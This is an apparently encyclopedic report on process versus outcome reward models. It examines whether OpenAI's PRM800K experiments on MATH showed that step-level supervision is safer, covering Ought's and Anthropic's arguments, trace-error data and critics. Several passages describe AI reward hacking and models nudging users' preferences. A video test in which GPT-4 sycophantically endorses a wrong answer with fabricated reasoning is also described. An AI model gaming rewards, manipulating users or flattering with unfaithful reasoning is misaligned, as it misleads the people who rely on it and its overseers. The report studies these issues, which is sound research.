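# Process reward models and the claim that they vindicated process-based supervision for safety

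## Process and outcome supervision, and why safety researchers preferred the first

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores the whole solution by predicting whether it reaches the correct final answer. Developers use both to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at tasks that take several steps of reasoning, and have tested them mainly on mathematics. The two models correspond to two kinds of training feedback. *Outcome supervision* is feedback based only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a problem is right. *Process supervision* is feedback on each step, based on the step itself.

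The choice between process and outcome supervision matters for safety as well as accuracy. In 2022 and 2023, some AI safety researchers argued that a system rewarded only for results may get them by means nobody wanted, and that people should therefore supervise how the work is done. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI then found, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), that a process reward model picked out correct solutions to hard mathematics problems more reliably than an outcome reward model did. They presented this as good news for safety, since the method that safety researchers favoured seemed not to reduce performance. But the result may not support that conclusion, because what the reward models compute has less to do with the safety argument than the shared word "process" suggests.

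### Policies, rewards and reward models

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches it to continue passages, which is not the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a raw model that continues a line about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Developers train the model further to answer questions, partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some procedure gives the output a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Researchers call the model that produces the outputs the *policy*, or the generator.

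The reward can come from a rule or a program, such as a check against an answer key or a suite of software tests. This is called a *verifiable reward*. Where no such check exists, developers collect human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Lambert warns that the reward model's output is at best a proxy for what the designers want. A policy that trains hard against a proxy can earn high reward in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking* or gaming.

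Language models do better on reasoning tasks when they write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. This gives a supervisor something to grade besides the answer. In the DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated each line of the reasoning as an action that the policy chooses given the problem and the steps so far. They also point out that a written chain of thought does not by itself make the supervision process-based. All their models wrote out their reasoning, but some learned only from the final answer. The chain of thought also may not show how the model reached its answer, because most of the computation happens inside the network's activations.

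A reward model can also improve results without further training of the policy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a "verifier" to judge whether a solution was correct. At test time they had the language model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. This is *best-of-N selection*, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines formally: the policy writes N complete solutions, the reward model gives the i-th one a score rᵢ, and the output is the solution with the largest rᵢ. If a policy solves a certain problem one time in twenty, 100 attempts will contain about five correct solutions on average. A good reward model will pick one of them, while a poor one will pick a wrong solution that looks convincing. Best-of-N therefore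 tests how well the reward model judges solutions, but it doesn't show how a policy would change if developers trained it against the same scores.

### What the two reward models compute

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives compact definitions. An ORM takes a question q and a response x and returns

p = ORM(q, x),

the probability that the final answer in x is correct. A PRM takes the question, the earlier steps and the newest step xₜ, and returns

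pₜ = PRM(q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁, xₜ),

its estimate that this particular step is correct.

Labels for an ORM are easy to produce wherever an answer key exists. A developer samples solutions from the policy, compares their final answers with the key, and marks each solution right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues used that mark as the label for every token of the solution during training, and at test time they took the score at the last token as the score for the whole solution. The weakness of this method is that a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and still be marked right.

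Uesato and colleagues give an example of this. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask two times every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. Their model worked out six masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12, which is correct even though the statement about days makes no sense. They measure how often this happens with the *trace error*, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong reasoning step. They reported it separately for safety reasons, because anyone with an answer key can filter out wrong answers, but it is much harder to filter out wrong reasoning that leads to a right one.

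Step labels take more work than outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project the labellers stopped at the first negative step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates process reward models as far more costly than outcome reward models because every intermediate step needs a label. The gap narrows where no answer key exists, though. Lightman and colleagues observe that a person judging whether a whole solution is correct must in effect look for its first mistake.

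To choose between complete solutions, a developer has to turn the PRM's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. For a solution of k steps,

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. Take an invented solution whose three steps score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40. The product is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 ≈ 0.37, and the low factor shows that the trouble probably lies in the third step. An ORM might also give this solution 0.37, but nothing in that single number would show where the error was. It would not even show whether there was one bad step or several doubtful ones: three steps at 0.72 each also multiply to 0.37, and a reader of the PRM's scores can tell the two solutions apart at a glance.

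The step probabilities don't have to be multiplied. Lightman and colleagues also tried taking the minimum, which would be 0.40 in the invented example, and found only a minor difference in performance. Multiplying penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each come to 0.67, although no single step looks doubtful. Reinforcement learning usually adds the step rewards instead, which is how *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward. If those rewards are positive, every added step raises the sum, whereas an added step can never raise a product of probabilities.

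The practical attraction of step scores is that they help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a long attempt made it succeed or fail. An ORM must learn what a mistake looks like from many attempts marked only right or wrong. On hard problems most attempts contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" adds little information. Step labels show how many of the first steps were correct and where the first error occurred. Lightman and colleagues believe this explains their PRM's strong performance. Their explanation is about learning efficiency and does not depend on concerns about AI safety.

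### The argument for supervising process

The safety argument for process supervision came first, and it was more about whole AI systems than about grading individual steps of algebra. Stuhlmüller and Byun set it out in April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, for Ought, which was then building the AI research assistant Elicit. They claim little originality and credit any new ideas mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They describe a spectrum of machine-learning systems, from those built on "human-understandable task decompositions", with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, to those optimised as a whole for the final result.

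Their example of an outcome-based system is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi to expert level. Training adjusts its three parts together to raise the expected reward, so the part that looks like a model of the world need not represent anything a person would recognise as the world. Their example of a process-based system is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, and they did not need a record of earlier telescopes of the same design.

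In AI, process-based supervision means breaking a long task into short pieces, each meaningful by itself, so that people can demonstrate or grade each one. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a given person. The reviewer first pins down the question (what kind of iron, what benefit), then searches for papers, checks whether each one addresses the question and is a randomised trial with a low risk of bias, discards those that fail, and combines the rest. If no papers remain, the reviewer loosens the question and searches again. A person can check any of these steps without waiting to see how the patient does. Stuhlmüller and Byun call breaking long tasks into such pieces the fundamental problem of building a process-based system, and their whole case depends on its being solvable for the tasks that matter.

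Stuhlmüller and Byun expect two benefits from process supervision. The first is that AI becomes useful for tasks whose outcomes can't be observed, or can't be observed in time, such as forecasting over decades, setting government policy and doing AI safety research. A system that needs outcome data will first get good at things with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention or persuading them in short conversations, and they want to avoid a world where AI has advanced those skills faster than long-range judgement.

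The other benefit of process-based supervision is that there is no outcome measure to game. Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use proxies that don't fully distinguish what is good from what merely seems good. As systems improve, they are optimised harder against the proxy. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is an easier way to raise the measure than doing the job, optimisation will eventually produce a system that does so. For example, an outcome-based business adviser trains on returns and learns whatever decisions look good in hindsight, while a process-based one imitates decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor using AI tools to help evaluate them. Stuhlmüller and Byun use the heading "safety by construction" for this argument, but they claim only that if people understand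 the role of every component, "we may be able to avoid this failure mode". They also concede that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets the weights in each layer according to how well the whole network performs.

Uesato and colleagues developed the point about gaming later that year. An assistant trained to maximise the total satisfaction its users report may learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action when it happens, a later shift in their preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not select for the nudge, although the assistant could still nudge users by accident. (According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, approval of single actions without reward for their consequences, rests on different ingredients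 from Ought's.) Uesato and colleagues also noted that process feedback can require expertise that outcome feedback does not. A program can optimise a computer chip's layout for power consumption and area without a theory of good layouts, while step-by-step feedback would require detailed expert knowledge of chip design. Their rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. They listed the arguments about understanding and tampering among motivations "yet to be empirically validated", a caveat that matters given how later writers cited them.

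The best-known endorsement came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023). It compares outcome-oriented learning to trial and error, and process-oriented learning to practice with an expert coach, where success in any one round may hardly matter. Anthropic gives three reasons to prefer process-oriented learning. Human experts will continue to understand the steps AI systems follow, because developers will encourage only processes that have been justified to humans. AI systems will not be rewarded for succeeding by inscrutable or harmful means. They also should not be rewarded for pursuing problematic sub-goals such as deception or acquiring resources, since "humans or their proxies" will penalize these during training.

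Anthropic concluded that process-oriented learning "may be the most promising path" to AI that is safe and open to inspection, even for systems slightly more capable than people. It qualified this strong endorsement, saying that its reasons held "at least on a conceptual level" and that it wanted to find the method's limits and learn when mixtures of process and outcome training cause safety problems. The third reason also assumes that whoever grades the steps will recognise a deceptive one. Process-oriented learning was one of six research directions in the document. The three publications in a year show that people at prominent laboratories took the idea seriously before the OpenAI result appeared, though they do not prove a consensus in the field.

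### The worry that outcomes would win

Stuhlmüller and Byun did not expect the safer method to prevail by default. In their view, end-to-end training could almost always improve a system by any one metric. You start with a sensible division of labour, then let the optimiser adjust all the components to raise a global score. The score goes up, but the components gradually lose the meanings their designers gave them. Computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones, a history that Ought sums up as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". The large laboratories were also better equipped to train on outcomes than to collect feedback on process, and Stuhlmüller and Byun thought they preferred outcome-based methods even where those worked worse.

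But they hoped that impressive results from process-based feedback might shift institutional knowledge and "research tastes", and that laws on algorithmic transparency might help. They thought we would likely be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the world, even with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation. They also expected that trouble with early advanced systems would make the case for process plain to everyone, and that the question then would be whether anyone knew how to build process-based systems. The 2023 OpenAI paper looks like the sort of impressive result they had been hoping for.

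### Four things that "vindication" could mean

OpenAI itself connected the result to alignment. When a safer method performs worse, the lost performance is called the *alignment tax*. OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), reports that the tax was negative, "at least in the math domain", meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI also suggested that this could increase adoption, with good side effects for alignment, and that process supervision is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning. The paper adds that models may learn to exploit outcomes when these are an imperfect proxy. These are four separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

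The *performance claim*, that process supervision performs at least as well as outcome supervision, is the easiest to test. An experimenter can train two models that differ only in their supervision and score them on the same problems. A win in mathematics supports the claim only for mathematics, and only for the way the experiment used the reward model, whether to choose among finished solutions or to train the policy. The comparison should also account for the price of labels, because a fixed budget buys many more checks of final answers than of steps.

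According to the *adoption claim*, developers will therefore use process supervision, and safety will benefit as a side effect. No benchmark can establish this, because it depends on how companies go on to train the models they release. Developers also compare a method with the best current alternative, so process supervision would have to beat the ORMs of 2023 and then keep pace with every later improvement in outcome-based training. Even universal adoption would confirm only half of the claim, because safety would benefit only if one of the two remaining claims were true.

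One of these is the *legibility claim*, that process supervision yields reasoning that is sound and that people can follow. A step can have either property without the other. Low trace error, as rated by people who check the steps themselves, is evidence that the reasoning is sound. Tests of whether readers can follow an argument and find faults planted by an experimenter would be evidence that people can follow it. Neither would establish whether the written steps match the computation that produced the answer, a doubt that Uesato and colleagues raised about chains of thought in general.

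The *incentive claim*, that process supervision removes the reward for gaming outcomes, is closest to what Ought and Anthropic cared about and is the hardest to test. An experiment would need to train a policy on a task where gaming the outcome earns more reward than honest work, then compare what the policy learns under each kind of feedback. It would also need to check whether the policy games the step scores instead, since a PRM is a learned proxy for good reasoning and can score a step incorrectly.

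## The case that step-level reward models vindicated process supervision

The case rests mainly on a May 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that process and outcome supervision gave similar final accuracy on grade-school math problems, so developers had little commercial reason to pay for step labels. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, much more human feedback and harder problems. This time process supervision produced a clearly higher share of correct final answers, the measure that outcome supervision trains for directly.

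### How OpenAI built the two reward models

The problems came from MATH, a dataset of high-school competition mathematics. In a July 2023 talk to the OpenAI Forum, Hunter Lightman said it ranges from pre-algebra to some simple calculus. The best system solved 6.9% of the problems when the dataset came out, and Google's Minerva had since reached 50.3%.

Lightman and colleagues trained the base version of GPT-4 further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, then taught a copy, called the generator, to write solutions with one step per line. The generator wrote all the solutions in the main experiment, and the team did not try to improve it.

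The step labels had to come from people, and Lightman said in the OpenAI talk that the team ended up recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job at slightly better pay. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Lightman and colleagues kept mixing in check questions afterwards and dropped labellers whose quality slipped.

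The written instructions told labellers to mark a step neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contained only computations that were easy to verify. A step that also made progress towards the solution was positive, and one that failed any of the neutral criteria was negative. A positive label therefore depends on usefulness as well as correctness. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. How the team scored neutral steps made little difference to accuracy, which ranged from 77.4% to 78.2% across the four scoring rules they tried.

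Labeling steps only up to the first negative one helped keep the comparison between process and outcome supervision fair. For a correct solution, step labels give the same information as a single "correct" label, and for a wrong one they add only the location of the first mistake. Labeling later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage.

The labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After the team removed quality-control labels and steps that labellers couldn't complete, about 800,000 labels remained, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI released the dataset as PRM800K. To get enough training data, the team had moved 4,500 problems from MATH's test set into the training set, leaving 500 for evaluation.

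Most of the solutions in PRM800K are wrong, by design. Labelling solutions with obvious errors does little to improve the PRM, so the team looked for *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which the current PRM scored highly despite their incorrect final answers. The PRM must have misscored at least one step in each of them. The team collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds, so that labellers kept seeing errors that the latest version missed.

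Lightman and colleagues trained the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, marked against the answer key. This training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's. Adding the PRM800K solutions to it didn't improve the ORM. The ORM was therefore a strong baseline, although the two models were trained on different solutions.

### How much better the process reward model did

The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The PRM's selection had the right final answer on 78.2% of the problems, and the ORM's on 72.4%. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer without using a reward model, was right on 69.6%.

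The comparison with raw GPT-4 makes the gain look larger. *'Show Your Working'*, a video made within a day of the paper's release, described the 78% as almost double GPT-4's unaided 42.5%, but majority voting accounts for most of that rise. Process supervision accounts for the 5.8 points between the PRM and the ORM. This is still a substantial difference, since the PRM failed on 109 problems and the ORM on 138.

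The PRM's lead also grew as the number of solutions increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more solutions, because the larger pool contained more wrong ones that it scored highly, while the PRM stayed robust. For someone worried about systems that exploit their reward, this may be the most encouraging finding in the paper. It is a mild test, though, because the generator was not trained to score well on the PRM.

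Lightman and colleagues give examples of the PRM succeeding and failing. On one trigonometry problem, the generator succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, so the pool of 1,860 solutions would contain roughly two correct ones, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. Majority voting could not have found it. In another case, the PRM accepted a false claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms, when it repeats every 10. These examples are hand-picked, so they show what the PRM can do, but not how often it does so.

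The team then tested the same reward models on recent US Advanced Placement (AP) exams in three subjects and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. These exams came out after OpenAI had compiled GPT-4's pretraining data, so the generator could not have memorised the answers. Memorisation was a concern with MATH because people discuss its problems online.

| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
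|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, best of 1,860 | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus, best of 100 | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry, best of 100 | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics, best of 100 | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12, best of 100 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All newer exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(Lightman and colleagues give the number of exam questions as 224 in their text, but the rows of their table add up to 234.)

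The PRM came first on every exam, while the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP subjects. The samples are small, and the PRM's lead over the ORM on the AMC is three or four problems. The exams are also similar to MATH, with short answers that can be checked against a key, and Lightman and colleagues claim only that the PRM tolerates "a modest amount of distribution shift". Still, the result makes it unlikely that the PRM had merely learned the quirks of one dataset.

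### Whether the step labels made the difference

The main experiment could not show why the PRM outperformed the ORM. The PRM was trained on fewer but much more carefully chosen solutions, and perhaps that selection mattered more than the step-level labels. The ORM was also at a disadvantage because its training solutions were graded against an answer key, so those that reached the right answer through bad reasoning were labeled correct.

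Collecting a second set of human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM as a substitute labeller. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator, and trained small reward models, with about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4, on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it judged wrong;
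- one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- one label per solution from the answer key.

When choosing the best of 500 solutions, the reward models trained on step labels picked a correct one most often at every dataset size, so the careful selection of solutions can't explain their whole advantage. Reward models trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels also did noticeably better than those trained on labels from the answer key, which suggests that solutions that reached the right answer by luck had been damaging the ordinary ORM.

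It is debatable which of the two whole-solution baselines counts as outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues prefer the one labelled by the large PRM, because MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of right answers from bad reasoning, and they invite readers to decide for themselves. But the large PRM was trained on human judgements of individual steps, so its label for a whole solution already reflects the quality of the reasoning. A defender of process supervision can fairly count both gaps as gains from checking the reasoning. One comes from rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the other from knowing where the mistake is.

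Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's success to easier credit assignment, but that doesn't settle whether its advantage would last. In the OpenAI talk, Lightman attributed the gap that remained after removing lucky answers to denser feedback, and said that a lot more data might close it. If so, process supervision teaches a model to recognize mistakes faster, but a developer could get the same result with enough answer-checked solutions.

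The same experiment may explain the earlier tie on grade-school problems. In the small-scale results, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and Uesato and colleagues had worked at roughly that scale. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision pulls ahead when there is more of it. This is plausible, though the two studies also used different models and problems.

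Step labels cost money, so the team also measured how many they saved by choosing which solutions to label. They trained a small selector model on one solution per problem, then used it to score how convincing 1,000 more solutions to each problem were. In the resulting training sets, 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. They estimated that each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on random solutions. If that ratio held for the human data, PRM800K was worth about two million labels on random solutions. However, the gain seemed to shrink in the largest dataset, and when the team retrained the selector during data collection, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose.

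### From better reward models to safer AI

OpenAI's case for treating this as good news for safety can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Process supervision rewards a model for following steps that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision can reward a bad route to a good result.
2. A model trained on endorsed steps is safer, because people can follow its reasoning and it has no imperfect outcome measure to exploit.
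3. Process supervision also performs better, so its alignment tax is negative.
4. Developers feel pressure to deploy the most capable model they can, and so tend to adopt the method that performs better.

Therefore, developers who take up process supervision for the sake of performance will make their systems safer as a side effect.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require developers to care about safety, so it answers Stuhlmüller and Byun's worry that outcome supervision would win. By the paper's figures, the alignment tax was negative, since process supervision scored 5.8 percentage points higher than outcome supervision on MATH and 9.1 points higher on the newer exams.

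Those figures leave out the cost of labelling. The ORM's labels cost almost nothing, while the PRM needed a million judgements from people with advanced training. A company choosing between the methods would count that expense, even though the usual definition of an alignment tax covers only performance. OpenAI could reply that outcome supervision is unusually cheap on MATH because the dataset has an answer key, which most valuable work lacks.

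When an audience member at his OpenAI talk asked about mathematical proofs, Lightman said that step-by-step checking suits them better than most of the alternatives because it doesn't need a final answer. He added that harder mathematics needs supervisors with more expertise, and that people able to grade solutions at the International Mathematical Olympiad level would be expensive and hard to find. So the method extends to tasks without answer keys, but only where competent graders are available.

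The experiment directly supports the premise about performance. The premise about developers' incentives is a plausible generalisation about the industry. The other two premises rest on the conceptual arguments in the previous section. When Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer", they cite Stuhlmüller and Byun. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse, although the study had trained only the reward models and not the generator.

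OpenAI wrote in both the paper and the announcement that it is unknown how far the findings generalise beyond mathematics, and called for work in other domains. It added that if they do generalise, process supervision may offer "the best of both worlds". With this qualification, the claim is that one obstacle to a promising safety method turned out not to exist in mathematics.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman AI at the time, offered a version of the case that depends less on the alignment tax. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said that step-by-step feedback had proved "much more effective" than training on the solution alone, but that it was "very unclear" whether it would compete with end-to-end reinforcement learning in the long run. He planned to build an AI system that does alignment research by training it on small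 tasks that people can judge and then combining the results. Its developers could accept a higher tax because the system would only have to be useful and trustworthy, not compete in a market.

Leike's version of the argument would still hold if outcome-based training turned out to perform better. But if process supervision reduces performance, ordinary developers have no commercial reason to use it, and only projects that choose to accept the loss get the safety benefit. That benefit also has to be real, since it is then the only reason to use process supervision.

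### Who repeated the claim, and as what

People at OpenAI presented the finding as a safety result from the first day. In its Twitter announcement, which Business 2 Community reproduced, the company called it an "encouraging sign for alignment of advanced AIs". According to *'Show Your Working'*, chief executive Sam Altman called it a positive sign for alignment, and Leike described it as positive evidence for using process supervision to train a model to do alignment research. Lightman was more careful in his talk two months later. He said it was "possible" that process supervision was an example of a negative alignment tax, and that its value for aligning more capable models depended on whether it generalised beyond mathematics.

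Much of the press treated the work as a remedy for hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence. A New York lawyer had just been caught filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented, which encouraged this interpretation. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI hallucinations* (2023) and ITPro's *OpenAI aims to reduce generative AI 'hallucinations' with new training method* both presented the work this way, with easier-to-explain AI as an added benefit. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-4's mathematical reasoning with a new form of supervision* did report the negative alignment tax and OpenAI's warning about other domains. The podcaster Nathaniel Whittemore expressed the larger hope in an episode title, *Can OpenAI's New GPT Training Model Solve Math and AI Alignment*.

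The outside experts whom CNBC consulted were less enthusiastic, mostly for reasons unrelated to the alignment argument. In EPIC's *OpenAI is pursuing a new way to fight A.I. 'hallucinations'* (2023), Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, doubted that the work alone would do much to reduce misinformation in real use and wanted to know whether OpenAI would put it into products. Sarah Myers West, in remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, welcomed the attempt to reduce errors but noted that OpenAI had released a small set of feedback data but withheld basic details of how it trained GPT-4. International Business Times reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University regarded the paper as a preliminary observation.

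Jeremy Kahn, writing in Fortune (2023), took the alignment claim seriously but disputed the claim about performance. His example was Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the world's best human Go player in 2016. Almost everyone watching thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo learned such moves because its reward in self-play depended only on winning. Kahn argued that human experts grading each move would have marked this one down, and that process supervision would likewise give us AI systems that are "well-aligned, but incapable of genius".

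Kahn's objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. Even someone who would never have thought of a surprising step in a proof can check it on the spot. One of the PRM's top-ranked solutions used an algebraic identity that Lightman and colleagues thought could be considered insightful. But the value of a surprising Go move may become clear only dozens of moves later. So the negative tax in mathematics could coexist with a large positive one in strategy, business or any other field where good steps look wrong to current experts. Ought had wanted process supervision for such long-range judgements.

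*'Show Your Working'* raised a different doubt. The presenter told GPT-4 a wrong answer to one of the paper's problems and asked whether it agreed. GPT-4 agreed and gave a detailed chain of thought in support. He concluded that rewarding good-looking steps might produce whatever account of the method most reassures people, whether or not the model had used that method. He still hoped that Leike was right.

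The claim also entered teaching material on AI safety. *Process Oversight*, a chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, cites Lightman and colleagues for the view that process supervision "theoretically mitigates" specification gaming, its term for what this report calls reward hacking. It suggests that the method might also produce more aligned outcomes in long-term planning and decision-making, which goes well beyond what the experiment tested. The chapter presents the result mainly as evidence for a safety method, though it also warns that grading steps takes more expertise than grading results, and that supervising a model's reasoning won't catch harms the model didn't consider.

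Technical papers have tended to cite the work of Lightman and colleagues for narrower claims about reasoning performance. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) credits them with showing that process supervision "significantly outperforms" outcome supervision, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* lists fewer errors in mathematical reasoning among the advantages of process supervision. Neither passage mentions alignment. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says process reward models are more reliable than outcome reward models, but objects that a learned judge of steps is itself opaque and can be gamed.

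## The objection that the experiments measured accuracy and not safety

OpenAI credited process supervision with training a model to reason in ways that people endorse, but the team had used it only to train reward models. Lightman and colleagues call training the generator with reinforcement learning "a natural next step" and say they left it out on purpose. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about how a generator behaves when developers reward its steps, which is what the legibility and incentive claims are about.

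### A reward model without a trained policy

The generator was trained with feedback only on its final answers, not on its individual steps. To teach it to write one step per line, Lightman and colleagues prompted the base model to solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with the right final answer, and trained the generator on those for a single pass. They meant this to teach the format rather than new skills, and it probably did little else.

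The experiments also judged success by an outcome, whether the final answer was correct. A solution that reached the right answer through a false step counted as a success, and a PRM that chose a sound solution instead scored no higher. The PRM could therefore have chosen sound reasoning on fewer than the 78.2% of problems it was counted as solving. Labellers had already read about 100,000 solutions, so checking the 500 that the PRM chose step by step would have added very little work, but the paper reports no such check.

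Hunter Lightman acknowledged part of this in his OpenAI talk, saying that the team had used the data only to train reward models and that how to train models to write better solutions in the first place was an open question. He found it puzzling that GPT-4 could learn to point out wrong steps and yet went on writing them. But he also said that step-level supervision performed better than "end-to-end optimization, which often results in uninterpretable, less aligned reasoning". The experiment included no policy optimised end to end, and no one rated how readable or aligned any of the reasoning was.

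Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, quickly noticed that the experiments measured accuracy and not safety. One commenter on OpenAI's announcement granted that it gave compelling arguments for expecting a negative alignment tax, but said the results concerned capabilities and "don't explore application of the method for safety, except by drawing an analogy". Another asked what alignment could mean when the task is to solve a maths problem, and what an unaligned chain of thought would look like. A third professed shock that more laborious human feedback had produced a better result.

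The first commenter's objection seems right to me by definition. To find an alignment tax, an experimenter has to know that one method is safer and then compare performance, and Lightman and colleagues relied on earlier arguments that process supervision is safer. If those arguments are sound, the tax was negative. Otherwise, the experiment found that a more expensive way of training a reward model works better, which is useful but isn't a result about alignment.

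### How final answers shaped the step labels

Outcomes could also influence the step labels, because labellers could see the correct final answer. Lightman and colleagues provided it because it sometimes helped labellers sort out their own misunderstandings. Uesato and colleagues had already noted that people who grade steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to what they know about the outcome. A labeller who sees a solution heading towards the wrong number knows to look for a mistake. In forecasting or policy advice, where Ought most wanted process supervision, labellers would have no correct answer to compare against.

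The team also used outcomes to choose which solutions the labellers saw, searching for convincing ones with wrong answers. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, according to Lightman and colleagues. Such a search finds only errors that change the answer, because the answer key accepts a solution whose bad step happens to do no damage.

So the PRM was trained on relatively few solutions that reached the correct answer despite a mistake in the reasoning, which are the ones counted in trace error. It may have learned to recognise them anyway, because a false statement looks much the same whatever follows it. We can't tell how well it did without a measurement of trace error.

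### The DeepMind study that counted reasoning errors

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI cite Uesato and colleagues for the claim that process supervision mitigates models' tendency to reach right answers through wrong reasoning. The cited study comes closer to a safety test than the OpenAI study because Uesato and colleagues trained policies as well as reward models, and had people check the resulting models' reasoning.

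They started from a language model with 70 billion parameters and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. Their most process-based policy learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions step by step. Their most outcome-based policy began with five worked examples in its prompt and then learned by *expert iteration*. In each round, the policy wrote 96 solutions to every problem, a filter kept some of them based only on the final answer, and the policy trained on those as if people had written them. This method needs between one and four tokens of human-supplied text per problem, while imitation needs hundreds.

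At test time, each policy again generated 96 solutions per problem. The team chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model, a step called *reranking*. They trained the PRM on 9,856 human step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. OpenAI later used about 80 times as many labels. Annotators saw the dataset's own solution next to the model's and marked the first "major mistake", meaning a step that was incorrect or that made the right answer unreachable unless the model undid it.

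To estimate trace error, two raters examined each of 200 solutions per policy, all with correct final answers. In the table, the low end of each range counts only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the high end counts those in which at least one did.

| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
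| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Expert iteration against an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then expert iteration against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
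| Imitation, then expert iteration against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Imitation and outcome training had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% and 23.5%, but they differed more in their reasoning. The outcome-trained policy's correct solutions contained a wrong step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the imitating policy. Reranking lowered these rates to 12.4% and to either 3.5% or 4.4%, which widened the ratio between them. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this difference, which is the best evidence in either study that process supervision changes how a model reasons.

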